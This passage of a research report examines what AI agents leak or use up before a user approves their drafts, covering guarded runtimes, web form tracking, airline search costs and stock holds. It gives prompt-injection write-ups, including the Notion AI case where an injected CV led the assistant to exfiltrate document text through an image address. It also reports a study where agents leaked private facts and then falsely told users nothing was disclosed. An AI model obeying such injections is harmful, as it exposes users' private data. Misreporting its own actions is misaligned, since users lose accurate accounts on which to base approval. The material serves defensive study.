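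*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to agents that use a web browser. It always lets an agent examine a page that has already loaded, because this sends nothing. It treats opening a new page, or typing into a form without submitting it, as sending data to that site. By this rule, Dana's agent disclosed her details to the coach company when it filled in the form. But SPIDES has the same exception for trusted data, so it might have let the agent type her details without asking her. On 28 mock websites, it blocked all 56 attacks with every model, and agents completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks.

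Other designs make narrower checks. *AgentBouncer* (2026) sends all of a coding agent's outside traffic through a proxy that examines the full address and contents of each request before forwarding it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts 69 tools from a public set of agent tests and lets 44 run unchecked because they read only the user's own data. It still checks the one tool that reads from outside, a web page fetcher, because the address it requests can carry data out.

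These checks don't limit what the agent reads. Ma and Schmid (2026) argue in *SecureClaw* that blocking a later action doesn't help once an agent has a secret that it can pass on through messages or memory. Their runtime keeps private documents in a separate store and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. An agent forwarding an invoice might see "INV_42", the supplier, the amount and the due date. Another program inserts the real document when it sends the approved email.

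On 496 tasks with attacks from El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark, this cut the share of tasks with a leak, either in the final output or between agents, from 94% to 3%. It also lowered success on a separate set of ordinary tasks from 70% to 61%. A summary with the city and date would be enough to find Dana a flight, but some program would still have to send the clinic's name to a search company to find its address.

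### What the designs depend on

All these runtimes depend on correct labels, which people or programs have to supply. When email had the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid messages. SPIDES relies on website operators to mark which parts of each page are private and which come from strangers, and few would have a reason to do so yet. Flowsh gives all data from one host the same label, which is crude for a site like GitHub, where anybody can post.

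The runtime must also detect every action. A plugin that contacts a server directly bypasses Atomix's adapters, and Chen and colleagues say that Cordon's guarantees don't extend to tools whose effects it can't observe. Even an action the runtime detects may do more than anyone approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but the database automatically adds a notification too. The paper's runtime, EffectMatch, holds the database transaction open, compares the actual changes with the approved one, and cancels them all if they don't match. Once a remote company has accepted a payment, EffectMatch can't cancel it and can only stop the later steps if the outcome is wrong or unclear.

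The researchers mostly tested their own designs on tasks or faults they had created, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents or tools. Some tests used public benchmarks, but these mainly measured whether agents finished the job, resisted attacks or leaked data in their outputs and internal messages, not what outside companies learned from the agents' ordinary requests.

People also played almost no part in these experiments. Programs made most of the commit decisions in the Cordon and Atomix tests. The Flowsh and SPIDES tests included approval requests, but a simulated approver answered them and always recognised an attack. Kim and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown whether their extra information would help real users decide. Dana, for example, might see a request to send data from her mailbox to a search company and have to work out from that whether the query mentioned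 oncology.

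## Observed cases of drafts and typed text leaving before approval

Notion is an app in which teams write and share documents, and its assistant, Notion AI, can edit them on request. In late 2025 the security company PromptArmor found that Notion saved the assistant's edits before the user had approved them, and that private text could leave in between. In the demonstration in PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, a user uploads a job applicant's CV, which contains a prompt injection, and asks for help updating a document that tracks candidates. Three things then happen in this order:

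1. Notion AI adds an image to the document, and Notion saves the edit. The image's address points to an outside server and contains the document's text.
2. The user's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address to that server, along with the text inside it.
3. Notion asks the user whether to trust the outside site.

By the third step, the server's operator can read the salary expectations, candidate feedback and diversity hiring goals in the server log. The warning shows the full address, so an attentive user could see which data is at risk and refuse, but refusing has no effect because the browser has already sent the request.

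### How Notion responded

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that screens such reports for Notion. HackerOne asked for a different write-up, received it the same day, and closed the report as "not applicable" on 29 December. PromptArmor published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion, which had apparently never seen the report, contacted PromptArmor that day and had a fix for document edits running by that night.

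PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products to businesses, so it benefits from alarming findings, but that matters little here because Notion confirmed and fixed the flaw. PromptArmor staged the attack itself and didn't report any theft from a real user. The case shows that an approval step in a widely used product came too late, but not how often private text left this way. Collecting more such reports wouldn't give a rate either, because security companies publish the flaws they find but don't report the products in which they found none.

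The attacker put the document's text into the picture's address. If Notion AI had added a harmless outside picture to an ordinary document, the browser would also have contacted the picture's server before the user answered, but the request would have revealed little more than that someone had opened a page.

PromptArmor recommended that Notion load external images in the assistant's edits only after explicit approval and restrict which sites a page can contact. The second measure works even when the model has been manipulated.

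Image addresses were still a problem for other products late in 2026. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 5 December that three related attacks, together called ReLeak, had been found against Microsoft 365 Copilot. One of them used an image address, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes another outlet's report. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks.

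### Drafts that contact a server when someone looks at them

PromptArmor found a related flaw in Notion Mail's drafting assistant, whose email drafts could display images from outside servers. If a user asked for an email based on two Notion pages and one contained a prompt injection, text from the other page or from the request could be sent to an outside server in an image address while the email was still a draft. PromptArmor considered the risk lower than in Notion AI because the drafting assistant seemed to read only the Notion sources that the user named. Notion confirmed a fix for document edits, but PromptArmor's account doesn't mention one for email drafts.

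Notion could have prevented the leak from documents by asking the user before saving. That wouldn't have helped in Notion Mail, because the user has to see a draft to judge it, and displaying the draft contacted the server. A runtime like Cordon, which keeps unsent messages in an outbox, could leak information the same way if its approval screen loaded images from the web. A safe preview would show an empty box in place of each image, with the image's address as plain text.

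### What a sender learns when an agent opens a message

Senders have long used remote images to learn when people open their emails. The message contains an image's address instead of the image itself, and the recipient's mail program fetches the image when the recipient opens the message. If the sender gives each recipient a different image address, the server's log shows who opened the message and when. The image can be a single transparent pixel.

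Others besides the sender may also learn this. Steven Englehardt and others signed up to mailing lists and opened the emails that arrived. *Leaky Forms* (Senol, Acar and colleagues, 2022) recounts that 30% of those emails, when viewed, disclosed the recipient's address to at least one outside company.

With a read receipt, the sender openly asks to be notified when the message is opened. The recipient's mail program prompts the reader for permission, sends the notice automatically or ignores the request, depending on the program and its settings. In a workplace, an administrator may have chosen those settings.

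Whether Dana's agent triggers any of this depends on how it reads her mailbox. An agent that retrieves messages through an API usually gets the text and the image addresses without fetching the images. An agent that opens her webmail in a browser loads whatever the page would load for Dana. Some mail services fetch images through their own servers, which hides the reader's location, or fetch them all in advance, so the sender can't tell whether anyone has read the message.

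The disclosure is usually small, but it can be false. Suppose Dana's manager has sent her a message about staffing and requested a read receipt. The agent opens it late at night while checking which days she could take off. The manager now believes Dana has read the message and is ignoring it, but Dana doesn't know it exists. Rejecting the travel plans wouldn't withdraw the receipt. Turning off read receipts and remote images for the agent's sessions would prevent the problem with little downside, since an agent rarely needs the pictures in an email.

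### Where an unsent email is stored

Most webmail pages send the text of an unsent email to the provider's server every few seconds, or whenever the writer pauses, though people tend to think of drafts as private. This autosaving protects the text if the browser crashes and lets the writer continue on a phone. An agent that uses a tool for creating drafts produces the same kind of server copy in one step.

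Other people and programs may have access to that copy. Anyone Dana has delegated her mailbox to, such as an assistant or a colleague covering for her, may be able to open the drafts folder, depending on the permissions. Her employer's retention system may keep a copy, as with the Google Vault searches described in the first section. Apps she has connected to her mailbox, such as those for scheduling meetings or tracking expenses, may also be able to read her drafts.

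Autosaving can also preserve text that the reviewer never sees. Suppose the agent types the leave request into Dana's webmail and first writes that she needs two days "for an oncology appointment". It then changes this to "for personal reasons" to give less detail, and asks for her approval. Dana sees only the second version. If the page saved the text before the change, the server also received the first version, and a phone or a backup system may already have copied it. Composing the text in the runtime and saving only the finished version would avoid this.

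### When Copilot read confidential drafts

Other software can read drafts against an organisation's instructions, as a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat showed. Copilot Chat answers employees' questions from their emails and files. An organisation can label an item as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from using it, but in early 2026 that policy failed in two email folders, Sent Items and Drafts.

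Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from these folders despite their labels. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th. The article describes a test in its author's own organisation after the fix arrived there. He sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents, which is how the policy should work.

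The fault was narrower than some headlines implied. McMahon's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* reported Microsoft's position that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. According to GMX, Microsoft told the BBC that the user had written the emails. Dana's manager couldn't have used the fault to read Dana's drafts. However, a reply usually quotes the message it answers, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in these folders, including what other people had written.

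The scale of the fault is unknown. TechInformed found no information in the public copies of Microsoft's notices about when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Office365ITPros puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million, but that only indicates how many people could have been affected.

An agent's drafts may include text that the user has never read, or has read and rejected. If Dana left the rejected leave request in her drafts and later asked an assistant what she had arranged with her manager, it might tell her about two days' leave that she never requested. Office365ITPros also mentions an argument that exposed drafts matter less than exposed sent messages, because a draft is personal to its author and nobody else has received it. This is reasonable for an email that a person has half written, but it fits an agent's drafts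 less well. The advisory concerned labelled emails only. An assistant with access to the mailbox may read unlabelled drafts in normal operation, and an agent may not label what it writes.

Shared folders make this worse. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) warn that this can be a lot. If Dana's agent saved her itinerary in a folder shared with her team, a colleague who asked Copilot who was away that week could get an answer that mentioned the clinic.

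### Forms that send text before anyone submits them

The most important step in Dana's trip was typing her details into the coach company's form without submitting it. A web page can run scripts that read a field as soon as someone types in it. Many of these scripts are useful, such as those that suggest the rest of an address or check that a username is free. Others belong to advertising and analytics companies.

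Senol and colleagues measured how often websites send out a typed email address before the user submits the form. In May and June 2021, they sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular websites, once from Frankfurt and once from New York. If a site's front page had no email field, the browser followed up to ten links to look for one. It typed an email address unique to that site, at an irregular pace to resemble a person, then moved to the next field without submitting the form. The researchers then searched the outgoing traffic for the address, including encoded, compressed and hashed versions. A hash is a code calculated from the address, and the same address always produces the same hash, so two companies can use it to recognise the same person.

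| Who received the email address before submission | Sites, visited from Frankfurt | Sites, visited from New York |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including the site itself | 4,395 | 5,518 |
| Any outside company | 2,633 | 3,790 |
| A tracking company | 1,844 | 2,950 |

The bottom row, the paper's main result, covers 3.0% of the sites where the browser could fill in an email address on visits from Frankfurt, and 4.8% on visits from New York. Senol and colleagues concentrated on trackers because a site may have a good reason to check an address early. The top row is more relevant to Dana because the coach company itself is one of the observers she might want to avoid. It shows that an address left the page early on about 7% of those sites from Frankfurt and 9% from New York. On most sites, the researchers saw no sign of the address leaving before submission, although their method would have missed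 custom encryption.

Passwords reached trackers on 52 sites, apparently by accident. Fifty of these cases were caused by the Russian company Yandex's session-recording tool, which lets site owners replay what visitors did. The tool's filter for skipping password fields failed on some sites, nearly all built with the same programming framework. Yandex corrected this after the researchers reported it.

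Rejecting cookies made little difference. The researchers compared consent choices on 7,720 sites. From New York, trackers received addresses on 228 of those sites when the browser ignored the consent box and on 199 after it rejected all data processing. From Frankfurt, the figures were 202 and 201. An agent that clicks "reject all" would therefore give Dana hardly any protection against this kind of collection.

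Over the next six weeks, the researchers received 290 emails at these addresses from 88 sites to which they had submitted nothing. Most offered a discount or invited them back. Dana was trying to keep her ride to the clinic out of her work mailbox. If the agent had given the coach company her work address, a reminder to finish the booking could have arrived there.

The advertising company Taboola told Senol and colleagues that it stored hashed email addresses for up to 13 months, while ActiveProspect, which certifies that consumers have agreed to be contacted, said it marked data from abandoned forms for deletion within 72 hours. Several sites, including Trello and FiveThirtyEight, said they hadn't known about the early collection and removed it. If a site's owner doesn't know what its forms send, an agent is unlikely to learn this from the privacy policy.

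### Later measurements

Web pages were still sending typed text before submission several years later. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) sampled 15,000 sites from the top million and filled in their forms from California, again without submitting them. On at least 3.18% of the sites, a third-party script detected the key presses and sent the captured data to an outside server. The data included general form text on 2.09% of sites, email addresses on 1.09% and phone numbers on 0.15%.

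Scripts can also read a field's contents without detecting key presses. Munir and colleagues found outside companies collecting form input this way on 14.5% of the sites. Some of this collection served the visitor, as when the search company Algolia collected text from search boxes to return results. The 14.5% figure therefore measures how often text leaves early rather than how often it is misused.

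These figures don't show whether early collection has become more or less common since 2021. Senol and colleagues tested only email and password fields on the most popular sites and concentrated on trackers. Munir and colleagues filled in every kind of field, included much less popular sites, and counted any outside company. Both studies probably missed some cases. In the later study, fifty sites sent marketing emails to addresses that nobody had submitted, but the researchers had detected scripts capturing keystrokes on only three.

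Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2025), in *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal*, examined how site owners set up the two most popular trackers that can collect form data. They checked 40,150 sites and found Meta's tracker on 28.2% and Google's on 72.6%. Owners had set Meta's to collect form data on 62.3% of the sites that used it, compared with 11.6% for Google's. On health sites, the figure for Meta's tracker was 30.8%.

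These are settings, and the trackers may collect the data only when the visitor submits the form. But Meta's tracker can respond to clicks on other buttons. In the 2021 crawl, Senol and colleagues found 17 sites where it sent a hashed email address although the browser had not clicked a submit button, apparently because it treated another click as a submission. An agent told not to submit a form might still trigger this by clicking "next", opening a menu or closing a pop-up.

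### An agent that fills in a form and waits

None of these web studies used an AI agent, but an agent that simulates key presses triggers the same scripts as a person. An agent that inserts the whole text into a field at once may avoid scripts that wait for key presses, but other scripts can still read the field. In February 2025, a security researcher writing in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* demonstrated that text typed by OpenAI's browser agent Operator could reach a website without being submitted, though the scenario no longer worked by the time of publication. OpenAI later published a rule on typing, which this report covers with the other published rules on when an agent must ask.

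Collection of form data before submission matters more in a staged workflow than in ordinary browsing. A person who submits a form a minute after filling it in was going to give the site those details anyway, though perhaps not its advertising partners. If an agent fills in the form before asking for approval, the page may already have collected the details by the time the user refuses to send them. The completed form may also stay open for hours until the user answers, which gives the page's scripts more time to read it.

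The agent could instead keep Dana's details in the runtime and show her a list of what it plans to enter. Once she agreed, it would type the details and submit the form straight away. Some forms make this awkward because they show a price or a timetable only after the visitor has filled in part of them. The coach company needs a date and a stop to show departure times, but it probably doesn't need a name. The agent could therefore enter the anonymous fields first and leave the name, phone number and email address until Dana had approved. However, some problems would appear only after her approval. If the site rejected her phone number or added a fee on the last page, the agent would have to ask her again.

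Blocking trackers in the agent's browser would help keep typed text from reaching outside companies. Extensions such as uBlock Origin stop requests to known trackers, but the built-in protections in Safari and Firefox stopped none of the leaks on the ten sites that Senol and colleagues tested by hand. A blocker does not stop a site from saving the form's contents on its own server.

Agents may also enter information that the user never meant to give. The attack in *GapLeak* needs no prompt injection and begins when a genuine web form asks for something the user hasn't supplied. The details at risk can belong to other people, such as family members or travelling companions. If the coach form had a box for assistance needs, Dana's agent might fill it in from her appointment letter. She could delete this when she reviewed the finished form, but if the site collects text before submission, the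 company would already have it.

An agent can disclose a private fact without typing it. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that had private information about the user in their context and instructions not to reveal it. They revealed it through their actions in 61.1% of sessions. For example, when the information was the user's affiliation, agents that had read it took the matching route through the site 90.3% of the time. If the coach company had separate pages for clinic patients and other passengers, a single click by Dana's agent could reveal which group she belonged to.

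In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user in its final message that it had disclosed no personal or account information. Dana would read a message like that while deciding whether to approve the trip. She would have better evidence if the runtime, rather than the model, logged the pages the agent opened and the fields it filled in.

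## Figures on searches made and stock held before a purchase

When Dana's agent looked up fares, the booking service and the airlines did unpaid computing work. The travel industry tracks such work with the look-to-book ratio, the number of searches suppliers answer for each ticket they sell. If 100 people each make 20 searches and ten of them buy a ticket, the ratio is 200 to 1.

In a staged workflow, the ratio of searches to purchases depends on how often users refuse. If an agent makes *s* searches to prepare each trip and users approve a share *p* of the trips, the ratio is *s*/*p*. At 40 searches per trip, it is 40 to 1 if users approve every trip and 160 to 1 if they approve a quarter of them. When Dana refuses, the airline has already used the computing time and loses the sale that would have paid for it.

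### Why a fare search costs money

Airline fares are harder to store and reuse than a news article, which a server can store once and send to millions of readers. Burke, who works for the aviation data firm OAG, explains in *Look-to-book and the end of the old travel tech architecture* that a stored fare starts going out of date immediately, and that a fare tailored to one traveller is no use for anyone else. A calendar showing the cheapest fare for each day of a month can require about 450 requests, and a single reply from an airline can run to five megabytes.

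Airlines now put together more offers themselves. Travel agencies used to search mainly through global distribution systems, the networks that connect them to many airlines, and those networks paid for this work. Under a newer industry standard called NDC, the airline produces each offer on its own servers. Steve Clagg, a travel consultant, points out in a Business Travel News column that the airline then pays for every query, whether or not anyone buys.

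Heavy search traffic can also slow an airline's replies to everyone, according to Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches*. In an interview with Semyvolos in *Look-to-Book Explosion in Aviation*, the consultant Ann Cederhall recalls an extreme case from 21 years ago, long before AI agents. KLM had to shut down its host system because search traffic had sent it into a continuous loop.

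### Searches per ticket, estimated and projected

OAG has published the most widely repeated figures on how many searches precede a sale.

| Period | Searches per ticket | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Early online booking, up to about 2005 | 100 to 200 | An industry average, as OAG reports it |
| Mid-2026 | 10,000 to 20,000 | A rough estimate |
| "As early as this year" | Up to 200,000 | A projection |
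| By about 2030 | Around 2 million | Speculation |

Burke warns readers not to take the numbers literally. OAG pieced them together from two published accounts, one by the travel-technology company Sabre and one by Sebastien Gibergues, a consultant who had spent 25 years at Sabre's competitor Amadeus. The numbers also fit OAG's own fare data.

Gibergues set out his reasoning in March 2025, in PhocusWire's *You thought 20,000 search transactions for one ticket sold was bad*. He assumes that a person makes 20 searches before buying a ticket. A metasearch site, which compares prices from many sellers, turns each search into about 100 requests. Online travel agencies then add features such as month-long calendars, which multiply the requests by at least ten:

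20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000

Gibergues reaches 200,000 by assuming that an AI assistant will run 100 searches a day where a person would run ten. Each factor is a round number based on experience rather than a count from an airline's records, so the total is no more reliable than the least certain of them. If metasearch sites contacted 50 sellers instead of 100, the total would halve. Sabre's similar figures lend some support to the order of magnitude, but the two companies are in the same business and may share assumptions.

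Gibergues estimated the ratio at 20,000 for 2024 and thought it could pass 200,000 in 2025. In mid-2026, OAG still put it at 10,000 to 20,000, but again expected it to reach 200,000 within the year. By these estimates, the ratio hardly changed during the first two years in which people expected agents to raise it.

Very little of the rise so far can be traced to agents. Burke attributes the first tenfold increase to metasearch sites and the second to online travel agencies. Travel Weekly reports an estimate from IATA, the airlines' trade association, that bots working for large metasearch sites can produce 100 billion queries a day. Ratios also vary widely between sellers, reaching hundreds of thousands to one in some cases, so an average is a poor estimate for any one seller.

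More recently, a vice-president of Travelport, which runs a global distribution system, told PhocusWire that the company was seeing "skyrocketing" ratios and hosting costs, but gave no breakdown by type of customer. Such a breakdown would be hard to produce. Bryan Phelps, who runs a marketing agency, told PhocusWire in 2025 that agents may not show up in a website's visitor statistics because they often don't run the script that counts visits.

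According to Adobe data cited in *AI Isn't Ignoring Airlines. It Just Can't Read Their Fares* (Lee, 2026), traffic from AI sources to US travel sites rose 194% in the year to May 2026. This figure counts visitors whom AI tools refer to a site, so it leaves out the searches an agent makes while preparing a trip. Many agents can't read fares on airline websites because the pages rely heavily on scripts, so they use online travel agencies instead.

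### 881,076 fares for one ticket

Kiruba Shankar, the founder of an insurance technology company, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the Etihad Airways website for one ticket. According to Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search*, published in June 2026, the agent collected 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range, every stopover and every combination across four routes.

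A single search can return hundreds of fare options, so the agent didn't necessarily make 881,076 searches. If each of the four routes took the 450 requests that Burke gives for a month's calendar, the agent would have made 1,800 requests and received an average of about 490 fares from each. Those requests would cost $9 at half a cent each, the price one flight-booking company charges for excess searches. If every fare had needed its own request, the cost would be about $4,400. Both costs are only illustrations, since Shankar's agent searched Etihad's own site.

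Shankar wasn't attacking anybody, and told Skift that he was "just a user who outsourced a job to AI". A person would have given up after a few dozen searches, and Etihad's systems had always depended on that. A limit on requests, set before the agent started, would have spared Etihad some of the searches, but asking Shankar to approve the final ticket would not have, because the searches came first.

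The case is one man's account, first posted on LinkedIn, and he chose an unusually thorough way to shop. It is better evidence of what an ordinary user can now do with a ready-made tool than of what most AI travel agents do.

### Who pays when nobody buys

Searches look free because airlines and agencies recover the cost from ticket prices and commissions. A refused trip therefore shifts a small cost onto travellers who do book.

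Some companies charge for searches. Duffel, which supplied the sample holds for Dana's trip, expects at least one booking for every 1,500 searches and charges $0.005 for each search beyond that, according to its *What is Excess Search*. A developer with ten bookings in a month gets 15,000 free searches, so 25,000 searches would cost $50. Most airlines also set their own limits, according to Duffel's *Is there any limit to how many searches I can make*, which gives 1,000 searches per booking as an example.

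Under such a rule, the fee depends on how many drafts people refuse. Suppose a travel app's agents make 300 searches for each trip they draft. If half the users approve, the app makes 600 searches per booking and pays nothing extra. If one in ten approves, it makes 3,000 per booking, and the 1,500 above the limit cost $7.50. The app would probably recover that from the users who book, or set its agents to search less.

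Other companies charge for searches whatever the user decides. Ignav's *Simple pricing* lists fare searches at $2 per 1,000 successful requests after a free allowance, so the same 300 searches would cost 60 cents once the allowance is used up. Running the model also costs money. If Dana pays for her agent by usage, a refused draft costs her as much as an approved one. If she pays a flat subscription, the company that runs the agent absorbs the cost.

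These sums are small for one trip, and estimates of the total are weak. A theoretical model that Skift described in a newsletter put the infrastructure cost of an agent's searches at $35 to $65 per booking, compared with a commission of $25 to $30. Semyvolos cites an OAG estimate that the industry spent about $15 billion on shopping systems in the 2010s and might spend $90 billion as agents spread. Her article appears on the blog of AltexSoft, which sells help with reducing search traffic. Clagg complains that almost nobody has published a proper comparison of what a human search and an AI search cost each company involved.

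Airlines have begun to react, though not always because of cost. Mat Orrego, who runs the travel-technology company Cornerstone, told PhocusWire in 2025 that United Airlines had begun penalising agencies that search much more than they book. In November 2026, United banned AI agents from booking flights for travellers. According to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, so the ban is poor evidence that agents' searches had become too expensive.

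### Making searches cheaper

Suppliers can avoid much of the work assumed in the bleakest forecasts, in which every query triggers a full calculation at the airline. According to Smith (2026), in *Amadeus Has an Answer for AI's Infinite Search Problem*, Amadeus prepares answers to likely questions in advance and serves those to agents. For each query, Sabre's software returns a stored fare if it is good enough and otherwise requests one from the airline. Sabre reports that its stored fares match live ones 95% of the time and that the system cut look-to-book ratios by up to 28%. Burke cautions that such products are new and probably don't cover the fares on airlines' own websites, which change most often.

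OAG favours a different remedy, which it calls indicative pricing. Most people who look up Vienna to Tokyo first want to know whether the trip will cost $1,000 or $3,000, and a price range several hours old is enough for that. The airline would calculate an exact fare only for someone close to buying. In Burke's comparison, an airline with 200,000 searches per ticket that answers 99% of them from stored ranges runs 2,000 full calculations per ticket, while one with 20,000 searches per ticket and no stored ranges runs 20,000. Ten times as many searches could therefore require a tenth as many full calculations. OAG has an interest in this idea because it sells travel data, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

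It also means the look-to-book ratio is becoming a poor measure of cost. IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025), which drew on 14 airlines, 11 technology providers and 8 sellers, proposes counting the offers an airline generates per order, or the computing time it uses. An airline can already improve on measures like these while traffic grows. Accelya, which supplies airlines with retailing software, told Travel Weekly that its system ignores requests it identifies as useless, and that in one quarter its customers' bookings grew more than twice as fast as the offers they produced.

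Agents could also be less wasteful. Clagg reports engineers' objection that a well-built agent would compare thousands of options in its own memory and ask the airline to confirm only the best five. He accepts that this would work but doubts that the companies able to arrange it have much reason to.

In a staged workflow, Dana's agent could have shown her an indicative price from stored data, asked whether she still wanted to go, and requested exact fares only if she said yes. She would have had to answer twice, and the fare might have risen in between. Whoever stored the prices would still have received her query, so this approach saves computing more than it protects privacy.

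### How a shop holds an item for an agent

A search uses supplier capacity that is free again a moment later, whereas a hold makes a particular item unavailable to other buyers. Inventory services for shopping agents treat a hold as a record that expires after a fixed time, much like the "try" step in try-confirm-cancel.

In a hypothetical example, a shop has 12 rain jackets but never offers one of them online in case its stock count is wrong. An agent asks the shop to hold two jackets for 15 minutes.

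| Event | In stock | On hold | Available to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent arrives | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| The agent creates the hold | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| The user approves and the agent confirms | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Or the user refuses and the agent cancels | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Or nobody answers and the hold expires | 12 | 0 | 11 |

If an order contains several products, a well-designed service reserves all of them or none, so the user doesn't end up with a tent but no poles. It also rejects any confirmation that arrives after the hold expires. A user who approves in the sixteenth minute needs a new hold, and the jackets may no longer be available.

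Holds exist mainly to protect buyers. CartGenie, which makes software for online shops, explains that services such as PayPal and Klarna often take the shopper to another site to pay, and that someone else could buy the item in the meantime. A hold prevents the shop from selling the same item twice. Holds matter even more when several agents buy at once, since two of them can request the last one in stock within the same second.

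### Whether opening a checkout reserves anything

CartGenie's system starts the 15-minute hold when the customer clicks "Checkout", so an agent that only fills a cart takes nothing off sale. But many shops show the delivery charge only during checkout, and a user can't judge a purchase without the full price. An agent might click "Checkout" just to get the total for its draft, and start a hold that nobody asked for.

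Payment companies leave much of the handling of stock to the seller. Adyen's *Agentic Cart API integration* describes how the payment company passes messages between agents and shops. When an agent opens a checkout session, the shop must report its prices, its delivery options and whether the items are in stock, but Adyen doesn't require it to reserve them. If the shop does reserve them, Adyen can send it a cancel call when the shopper abandons the purchase or the agent ends the session, so that the shop can release the stock. This call is optional and off by default. Without it, the shop may never learn that the user refused, and the items stay on hold until the shop's own deadline.

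Another option is to reserve nothing and check again at the end. *Handle out-of-stock and price failures*, from the payment company Stripe, describes a call that Stripe makes to the seller immediately before a checkout completes, to confirm the price and the stock. Stripe advises sellers to try to keep failures caused by unavailable items below 5% of purchase attempts. Other customers can still buy an item while the user decides, but the user may approve a jacket and then learn that it has sold out. If the seller's system takes more than four seconds to answer, Stripe relies on the seller's last product list and lets the checkout continue, so a shop could still sell something it no longer has.

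The two best-known standards for such purchases are the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Shopify and several retailers. Both let a seller attach a hold to a checkout, so reserving stock before approval seems to be the seller's choice rather than automatic. An agent's developer can't tell from the protocol alone whether a draft order is keeping goods from other buyers.

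### Sixty jackets off sale

The same relation that gave the average number of airline seats on hold in the theory section works for a shop. Suppose agents place four holds a minute on a popular jacket, one jacket each, and every hold runs for 15 minutes:

4 holds per minute × 15 minutes = 60 jackets off sale at any moment

The agents place 240 holds in an hour. If 5% lead to a purchase, the shop sells 12 jackets and the other 228 holds end without a sale. Comparison shopping, and not just users changing their minds, could lower this rate. An agent comparing the same jacket in five shops might hold one in each, so even a user who buys would complete only one hold in five.

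| Hold length | Jackets off sale | Sales per hour at 5% | Holding time per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 12 | 5 hours |
| 3 minutes | 12 | 12 | 1 hour |

The figures slightly overstate how many jackets are off sale, because a hold ends early when the user buys. As with airline seats, holds do harm only when stock is short. If the shop had 60 jackets left, the holds would make its website show them as sold out, even though the agents' users would buy only about 12 in the next hour.

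A three-minute hold reduces the number of items off sale by four fifths, but the 12 sales are safe only if those buyers answer within three minutes. Buyers who take longer can still buy if the shop has plenty of stock, but may miss out if it doesn't. A hold makes little difference to a buyer unless stock is scarce, so shortening holds weakens them when they are most useful.

Cancelling refused holds promptly avoids some of this trade-off. If users took four minutes on average to answer and agents ended each refused hold immediately, about 16 jackets would be off sale, even though users would still have up to 15 minutes to reply. For a shop that reserves stock at the start of a session, turning on Adyen's cancel call would probably help more than shortening the deadline, though it wouldn't help with users who never answer.

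Many users give a task to an agent so they can do something else, so a 15-minute hold may expire before they see the approval request. An agent might place a new hold each time the old one expires, which would take 32 holds to keep one jacket through an eight-hour night. Denial-of-inventory attacks, described in the first section, use the same technique. Keeping all 60 jackets off sale for a day would take 5,760 holds of 15 minutes or 28,800 of three minutes. A simple program could place either number, so shorter holds alone wouldn't stop an attacker. Limiting how often one customer can renew a hold would work better, and would also stop an overzealous agent from renewing holds repeatedly.

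The rates in this example are invented. To know whether agents were reducing its sales, a real shop would need to use its own records to compare the number of holds that ended without a purchase with the number of customers who left because an item appeared sold out. The second number is harder to get because most people who leave don't say why.

### Money set aside on a card

A shop can also place a hold on the customer's money by asking a bank to authorise a card payment. The bank sets the amount aside until the shop collects it or the authorisation ends, and the customer can't spend it in the meantime. If the shop never collects the money, the customer may wait several days before being able to spend it again.

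In Adyen's standard process, the shopper confirms the payment before Adyen asks for authorisation, so a shopper who refuses has no money held. Problems are more likely just after approval. Sellers can turn on a final check of price and stock between confirmation and authorisation, but it is off by default. Without it, a seller might not discover that the item is sold out until after the bank has set the money aside.

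Travel bookings carry more risk, because a hotel may authorise a deposit even for a room with free cancellation. Suppose an agent reserves rooms in three hotels for its user to choose from, and each hotel authorises $400. The user picks one, and the agent cancels the other two within the hour. The cancelled bookings cost nothing, but $800 of the user's credit could be unavailable for days, perhaps during the trip itself. The agent could avoid this by showing the user the three rooms first and reserving only the chosen one, though that room may be gone by then.

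## Court cases and data-protection law on access before approval

If Dana refuses the trip, her agent has still read her mailbox and visited other companies' websites. The law can apply to those acts alone. Data-protection duties begin when the agent reads the mailbox, US hacking law concerns entry to a computer, and sharing a confidence can end legal privilege. None of the court cases below involved a person who refused an agent's draft, so they bear on refusals only indirectly.

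### When data-protection duties begin

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the "processing" of personal data, which Article 4(2) defines as any operation performed on such data, including retrieval, consultation and use. An agent that opens an appointment letter has therefore processed the personal data in it, whether or not a human approves the agent's draft. The UK's version has the same definition.

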